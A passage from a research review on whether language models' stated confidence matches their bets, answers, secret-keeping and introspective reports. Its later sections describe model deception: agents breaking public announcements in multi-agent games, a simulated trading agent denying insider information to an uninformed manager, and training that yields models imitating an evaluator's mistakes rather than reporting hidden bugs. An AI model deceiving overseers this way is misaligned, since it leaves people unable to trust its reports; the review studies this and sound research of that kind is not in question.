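The researchers then used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for its forecast, and separately showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet. If a model's forecast is 60% and the market's probability is 45%, the model should bet on yes. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side favoured by its forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases.

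A model that sees the market's probability may move its estimate towards it, which could explain why the model bets less than its forecast implies. But if the forecast is 60% and the market's probability is 45%, an estimate that moves part of the way is still above 45%, so this can't reverse the bet. Random variation could reverse many bets when the forecast and the market are close, and a gap of 1 point counts the same in the match rate as a gap of 40. Even so, pure noise would lower the match rate only to 50%, so something systematic must have pushed the GPT models below that.

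The prompt is one possible cause. The Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print has only one worked example, in which someone whose estimate is 10 points above the market bets on yes. The coin prompt has an example for each side. If the other Metaculus prompts followed the same pattern, models may have leaned towards yes even when their forecasts were below the market. This would also explain why each model's bets under the two payoff rules had a correlation of about 90%.

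One of the two methods for measuring forecasts has a more basic problem. The researchers asked the model to answer only "T" or "F" and used the probabilities of those two tokens as its forecast, but these can measure how certain the model is about which answer to give instead of how likely it thinks the event is. A model that thinks an event has a 40% chance may answer "F" with near certainty, which the researchers would read as a forecast near 0%. If the market probability is 30%, the model should bet on yes, but the researchers would expect a bet on no and count a consistent model as contradicting itself. This problem can't explain all the contradictions, because models also contradicted the probabilities they wrote out.

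The choice of measure had a large effect in another of their experiments, in which a user tells the model that its answer is wrong. A consistent model should defend its answers more often when it is more confident in them. On one set of factual questions, the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's confidence and how often it stood by its answer was −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured it by how often 100 repeated answers agreed. Both calculations used the same responses to the user.

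In a third experiment, models could look up the answers to 400 trivia questions, and the prompt told them to search only if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and measure.

Pal and colleagues report that well-calibrated models were not much more consistent than others, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency. With seven models at most, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance, and only one of the 16 they report does, so these data can't show whether calibration and consistency are related. Pal and colleagues suggest that the gap between confidence and action may arise because the measures miss the confidence that the model acts on, or because the model has no fixed confidence. They think both explanations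 are partly right. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that repeated measurement can distinguish the two, because a fixed belief should become clearer with more answers.

### Answering when silence would pay

Newer models also ignore their stated confidence in some settings. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult questions, with one point for a right answer, a loss of λ points for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

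c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the ten models' decisions matched this rule between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more.

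Wang and colleagues also calculated how the models would have scored if they had applied the rule to their own reported confidence. Every model would have lost fewer points, and GPT-5 nano almost none, but all of them would still have averaged below zero, the score for declining every question. The researchers take the improvement as evidence that the models had useful information and failed to act on it. But the rule helped mainly by making overconfident models answer less often, so the improvement is weak evidence that their reported confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

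### Why the studies disagree

The studies apply different standards to similar behaviour.

| Study | What the model doesn't know | What counts as acting on its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Whether a patient has a condition | Some fixed payoffs could explain the decisions |
| Smolin and Wilder | A yes-or-no fact about a patient, player or experiment | One number predicts the answers, using thresholds fitted to the model |
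| Pal and colleagues | Whether an event will happen, or its own answer is right | Bets are best at the stated odds; searches and defences of an answer follow confidence |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether its own answer is right | The decision is best under the stated penalty |
| Sobotka and colleagues | An opponent's strategy, card, role or secret word | The move is best under the stated payoffs |

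Suppose a model accepts bets at 2 to 1 only when its reported probability is above 70%, although those odds justify accepting at anything above 33%. Judged by the odds, the model contradicts itself. But its decisions are easy to predict from its reports, so it would do well in Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, and it could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. A model that answers every question whatever the penalty is an extreme case. Its decisions give no information beyond its reports, and a strong preference for answering would explain them. Wang and colleagues show that the models don't follow the stated payoffs. This is a serious fault in a system that people rely on, but it doesn't mean that the reports misstate the models' confidence.

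Model capability also matters. In Smolin and Wilder's study, which used the same questions for every model, the link between reports and decisions was stronger in more capable models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) similarly finds that frontier models rarely give contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly, while models fine-tuned on a narrow task often do. Pal and colleagues' more negative results come from older models. But capability can't explain everything, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more consistent than much smaller open models when users challenged its answers. DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both Smolin and Wilder's study and Wang and colleagues', so it would be a good model to test on both sets of questions.

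Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask for reasoning before every answer, so the report and the decision have the same chance to draw on the evidence. Pal and colleagues limit true-or-false forecasts to a single character but let the model reason when betting, so the bet may rest on thinking that didn't go into the forecast. Sobotka and colleagues treated reports and moves equally, but didn't let their open models reason before either. Reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency, since GPT-5's average sufficiency result was only slightly better with high reasoning (5%) than with minimal reasoning (6%).

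A yes-or-no variable is also the easiest kind to report, because one number describes the whole belief. A belief about which of 19 cards an opponent holds takes 18 numbers. In Werewolf, one number is enough if the question is only whether a particular player is a werewolf. Knowing that Jamie has a 40% chance of being a werewolf may be enough to decide whether to accept a bet on Jamie, but not whom to vote for in a group of seven. The success of a single number in Smolin and Wilder's study is therefore weak evidence about games with many possible hidden values.

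Their cases are also single decisions. Even in Werewolf, the model reads a transcript up to one moment and answers a question about it. In a long game, a model must maintain a belief over many turns, as in the version of twenty questions in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), where it has to keep the same secret target. Beliefs can also become less accurate over time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several frontier models became more overconfident about their chances of success as they worked through multi-step tasks.

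The largest difference may be whether a study compares reports with behaviour or with the truth. Sobotka and colleagues found that reports about most hidden variables were less accurate than beliefs decoded from activations, but those reports could still predict decisions well. Suppose a model wrongly thinks that high blood pressure protects the kidneys. It will report a low probability of disease for patients with high blood pressure, advise against screening them and turn down bets that they are ill. One number would predict all 16 answers, and its concordance could be perfect. If the patients differed only in blood pressure, the model would still rank every pair of them in the wrong order.

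## Why a report can miss the belief: no settled answer, no access, or a motive to mislead

If a model reports a high card but bets as if the card were low, it may have had no settled estimate until someone asked for one. It may have based its bet on one estimate while a different computation produced its answer. Or it may have had a reason to give a false answer. If it had no settled estimate, its answers should vary when researchers repeat the question from the same point in the game. If it had no access to its estimate, it should describe its own state no better than an outside observer could. If it had a motive to mislead, its answer should depend on who is listening, even when the evidence stays the same.

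### No settled answer

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* uses a version of twenty questions in which the model chooses the hidden variable itself. The researchers give one model a list of ten numbers or ten words and tell it to pick one in secret. A second model asks yes-or-no questions to find out which one it picked. After each answer, the researchers ask a copy of the first model for the list position of its secret. The table shows the share of turns on which the reported secret changed.

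| Model | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The reported secret changed at least once in nearly every game. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the models allowed it, so random sampling can't explain most of the changes. The other player might never notice the changes. GPT-4o's reported number changed on 43% of turns, but a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers about numbers.

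A model with no stored secret could easily produce this pattern. When asked whether its number is even, it answers yes because that is an acceptable reply at that point. When asked later which number it chose, it names an even one because its earlier reply rules out the odd ones. Although the question refers to a past choice, the model only has to find a number that fits the transcript, and another number may fit as well or better on the next turn.

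The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to keep its answers to the private question close to its first one. Its reported number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. A stable report is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief, since the model's public answers still did not follow any single number.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a language model told to choose secretly in an ordinary chat holds no secret choice for its later answers to drift from. The model's state depends only on the text so far, so all runs with the same instruction and the same reply, "DONE", are in the same state, and none can hold a choice that the others lack. Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using ten numbered options. When asked later for their choice, the models spread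 their answers across the ten. When the prompt said that the secret choice was number 8, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8, and repeated questions produced essentially no drift. They also kept to a choice of their own in about 99% of cases once it had entered the text.

These models could keep a secret once they had one. But the argument from identical states is slightly weakened because it rules out only choices that differ between runs. A model could settle on the same option every time and then fail to report it. The wide spread of answers makes this unlikely, but those answers are themselves reports. An internal probe trained on many different lists could check whether one option already stands out before the model is asked.

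Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a secret number without asking the model to name it. They told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has picked one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1 across the ten numbers, whichever numbers it favours. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models almost always said no, perhaps because any single guess is probably wrong.

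One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 comparisons about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of the games. This result is less informative, because the model still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the prompt named the object and supplied the correct rankings.

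### Keeping the reasoning

Models that reason before answering could write the secret down in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat systems usually discard that reasoning after each turn. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) compared models that lost their reasoning with models that kept it. After four turns of Hangman, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the clues so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it revealed and reject the other four.

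Four open models passed between 2% and 12% of the time without their earlier reasoning, and between 82% and 98% with it. For the largest model, a short private note that the system updated every turn worked about as well as keeping the reasoning. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, keeping the reasoning helped less consistently. Qwen3 32B passed 16% of the time with its reasoning and 12% without it.

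Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model restricted to the public conversation must fail. Suppose the visible letters are "ca_" and the next guess is "t". The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". The model receives the same text in both cases, so it gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, and must sometimes be wrong. The proof assumes that the secret could differ between two identical conversations. It doesn't apply to a model that always chose "jazz" when someone proposed Hangman, since that model could work out the same word again on every turn. The result, like Shkolnikov's argument, therefore rules out a free choice that leaves no trace.

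An opponent's card is different because the evidence about it is in the betting history, so a model can recalculate the same estimate whenever it needs one, without storing anything. The twenty-questions results show that a fluent answer about a past mental state is no evidence that the state existed, though they don't show that models lack beliefs about their opponents. A model that bet out of habit could produce an equally fluent estimate of the card when asked.

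*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when an answer becomes settled by tracking the relative probabilities of the possible answers while a model writes its reasoning. It defines commitment as the first point where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses the lead again. Because the method starts only once the model has a question to answer, it can show that an estimate existed before the model put it into words, but not that it existed before the question.

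In games, asking a model the same question repeatedly is a rough test of whether it has a settled answer. In Karpov and colleagues' Mafia games, repeated answers agreed more often in round 1 than in round 0, which fits the idea that a model has no settled suspect at first and acquires one as evidence accumulates. For a stronger test, researchers could write the model's first answer into the player's private notes. If the later reports and votes then became steadier, the model had probably been forming a new opinion each time.

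### No access to the belief behind the move

A model might be unable to report a settled estimate that affects its bet. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour. For a language model, the question is whether its reports about itself are more accurate than another model's reports about it, given the same evidence. If they aren't, the model may be guessing about itself as an observer would.

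In *Looking Inward*, an early test of introspection in language models, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information the records lacked.

Song and colleagues (2025) point out another explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Two models trained on different data differ in many ways, and one of those differences could account for the gap. For example, a model that tends to choose the first option will also tend to choose it when predicting its own choice. It will look self-aware because the same habit affects both answers.

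Song and colleagues therefore compared models that resembled each other to different degrees. They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a later experiment by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. An outside model that read the same prompt and output could infer the temperature as accurately as the model that produced the output.

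Other experiments alter the model's activations directly, so that an outside observer has no evidence of the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their processing, and in some trials added a vector for a particular concept to their activations. The models sometimes reported the injection correctly and rarely reported one when none had occurred. Lindsey concludes that models can report their internal states accurately but don't do so consistently.

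Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were noticing only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models can detect an injection but can't identify the concept. Researchers outside Anthropic could not run these tests on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the newer results limit his interpretation but don't refute it for those models.

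Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment about competing beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given a text stating that the capital is Rome. Earlier researchers had measured from the model's activations how strongly it held each belief, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class after showing it some examples. Two models were right between 42% and 54% of the time. A simple classifier given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right between 50% and 57% of the time. The models may therefore have based their predictions on how familiar the names were, not on the beliefs.

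The most relevant positive result comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Singh and colleagues. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The models reported the weights accurately, and good controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred the weights from the prompt. This is evidence that a report can reflect what drives a decision. But training had fixed those weights, whereas an estimate of an opponent's card changes with every bet. A model could store facts about its lasting preferences and still have no way to read its current estimate.

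These results conflict partly because the experiments test different kinds of self-knowledge. Models did better when they had been trained for the task or were reporting a lasting preference, and worse when researchers compared them with a closely matched observer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

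### Measuring confidence without asking for it

The delegation game uses no self-reports. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, a model sees difficult questions and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate whose past accuracy it has seen. The team aims to get as many right as possible. The researchers asked the model all of the questions beforehand, so they know which ones it could answer. A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

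Eight of 11 models answered multiple-choice reasoning questions more accurately in the game than in the earlier test, but only two did so on short factual questions. Some of the failures came from delegating too much or too little, which doesn't show whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly in the earlier test. The highest value was 0.32. A model that got half the questions right in the earlier test and delegated half in the game would reach that value by answering 66% of the questions it had got right and 34% of those it had got wrong.

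A model's decisions about which questions to delegate are useful information about its confidence, but they may not require access to an internal state. Long or technical questions are harder for most models, so an outside observer could also guess which ones to delegate. The researchers found that models did use such cues, but that their decisions were still related to their earlier success after controlling for some of these cues. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports that models' token probabilities also predicted their decisions after similar controls, and describes the ability as limited and dependent on context. A stricter test would compare these decisions with those another model makes from the same questions.

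A second game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The researchers show it a question from the earlier test without its answer, tell it that the answer was wrong, and ask for a different one. To succeed, it has to predict its original answer and avoid it. In a neutral version, they tell the model that its answer was lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. For the four models with available probabilities, the new answer was the original second choice in 44% to 73% of changes, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly from the other three options. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 may have been choosing more randomly, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became less random, which is harder to explain without some ability to anticipate their own answers.

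Neither game involves a belief about an opponent, and reporting such a belief may not require introspection. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A poker model can likewise estimate the hidden card from the betting history and report the estimate without inspecting the state that produced its bet. The report will match the bet if the model does the same calculation when asked to report as when asked to bet. Lack of access therefore explains a gap between belief and action only when the calculations differ.

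There is some evidence that agents' reports and actions may draw on different sources. When Okcu and colleagues followed agents' reasoning, the agents' reported uncertainty fell only modestly around the point where they settled on an action, and corrections to individual beliefs accounted for few changes of preference. To test this explanation in poker, researchers could alter the activations that represent the opponent's card. If the bet changed in the expected direction but the report did not, the report probably had a different source. In Mafia, they could ask an outside model to predict a player's vote from the transcript and compare its accuracy with that of the player's own report. This would be a tougher comparison than simple transcript rules.

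### A motive to mislead

Players in games have reasons to hide what they think, and strategy may even lead them to vote against their suspicions. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate what an agent says privately from what it says in public. In each round, five agents privately write down what they plan to do and what they will announce. They then announce in turn, see everyone else's announcements, and choose their actions. The researchers ran six games for ten rounds with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

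How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game.

| Model, in groups of its own kind | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already planned over 90% of the breaks privately. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where everyone loses unless one player volunteers to make a sacrifice. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaks there, so it usually seems to have changed its decision after the announcements.

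The high rates of planning are weaker evidence of intention than they seem. The prompt for the final decision repeats the agent's private plan, so an agent may follow the plan because it has just read it. Shi and colleagues could measure this effect by hiding the plan from some agents before the final decision. The planning prompt also contains separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two should differ. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans are generated text and may not reflect the underlying computation.

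A false announcement doesn't always have an obvious motive either. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill, and each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 typically announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, which makes sense for a selfish player. Llama announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and its orders contradicted its announcements in 98.4% of cases. Researchers who counted only mismatches would call both models equally deceptive.

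Varying what the listener knows is a better test of motive. Shkolnikov had a model play a trading agent that receives a secret tip, trades on it, and is then asked by its manager whether it had inside information. The manager either already knows about the tip or knows only what the agent reports. The model has the same information about the trade in both cases, but a denial can mislead only the uninformed manager. When the manager didn't know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

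That is good evidence that the listener's knowledge affected the answer, although the effect was much larger with a positively worded question (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with a negatively worded one (8 and 1). The reason for the effect is less clear. Telling the agent to maximise returns made denial more likely even when denial would forfeit the gains, so the model wasn't simply pursuing the goal in its prompt. Telling it to hide the source raised the preference for denial by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a reason to hide the source.

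The honesty benchmark MASK compares what a model says under pressure with beliefs that researchers elicit separately. If the model's statement changes when only the pressure changes, the model probably wasn't just mistaken. But the separate answer is also a report, and it comes from a different prompt. Shkolnikov makes this objection to another study, which treated a model's answer to an easier follow-up question as its real belief. In a card game, researchers could ask a model in private which card its opponent holds, ask again where the opponent can hear, and compare both answers with the model's bet.

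A motive to mislead can't explain most of the inaccurate reports in the earlier experiments. Researchers usually ask their questions outside the game, where a model gains nothing by lying, and Sobotka and colleagues' models were inaccurate even about equilibrium strategies, which no player had any reason to hide. A single false answer may be an accident of sampling. When Shkolnikov asked about facts in the prompt, models sometimes gave the false answer while assigning a higher probability to the true one. Researchers who suspect a motive should therefore look for a change in the probabilities across many cases.

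### Whether training can guarantee honesty

Developers might try to remove any motive to mislead by rewarding honest answers during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that this can't be guaranteed to work when developers can't check every answer. Suppose they train a model to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, and the engineer is right about every training example. A model that reports its own best guess and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will behave identically in training, and both will do as well as the evidence allows. If they later see code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, the first model will report the bug and the second will say that the code is correct.

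The theorem concerns training methods that judge models only by their behaviour and have no preference between equally capable ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation, such a method may produce the model that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model will imitate those mistakes.

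The theorem is proved only for models that choose the best policy however the environment changes, which no real model does. The proof also relies on the model and its developers dividing the world into the same variables, and on every question having one clear meaning. An honest answer is defined as the value the model considers most likely, so the theorem doesn't cover reports of probabilities. It also gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. Real training methods may favour honest models for some other reason, such as simplicity, and the theorem doesn't rule out inspecting a model's activations.

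The theorem does not apply to card games as long as someone can turn over the card. The proof needs a situation in which the evaluator is wrong, and an experimenter who records every deal is never wrong about the cards. If the experimenter rewards correct guesses, the model does best by naming the card it considers most likely. In the paper's example, a football referee relies on assistants who are 99% accurate, and an infallible video review later checks the referee's decisions. The referee does best by following the assistants, and is honest even on the rare occasions when they are wrong.

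The escape covers only questions that the experimenter can check. A model trained on recorded cards might later advise on a real negotiation, where nobody learns the other side's true limit, and the theorem would apply again. Even in poker, a researcher can use the cards to check what the opponent held, but not what the model believed when it bet or whether the reason it gives is the real one.
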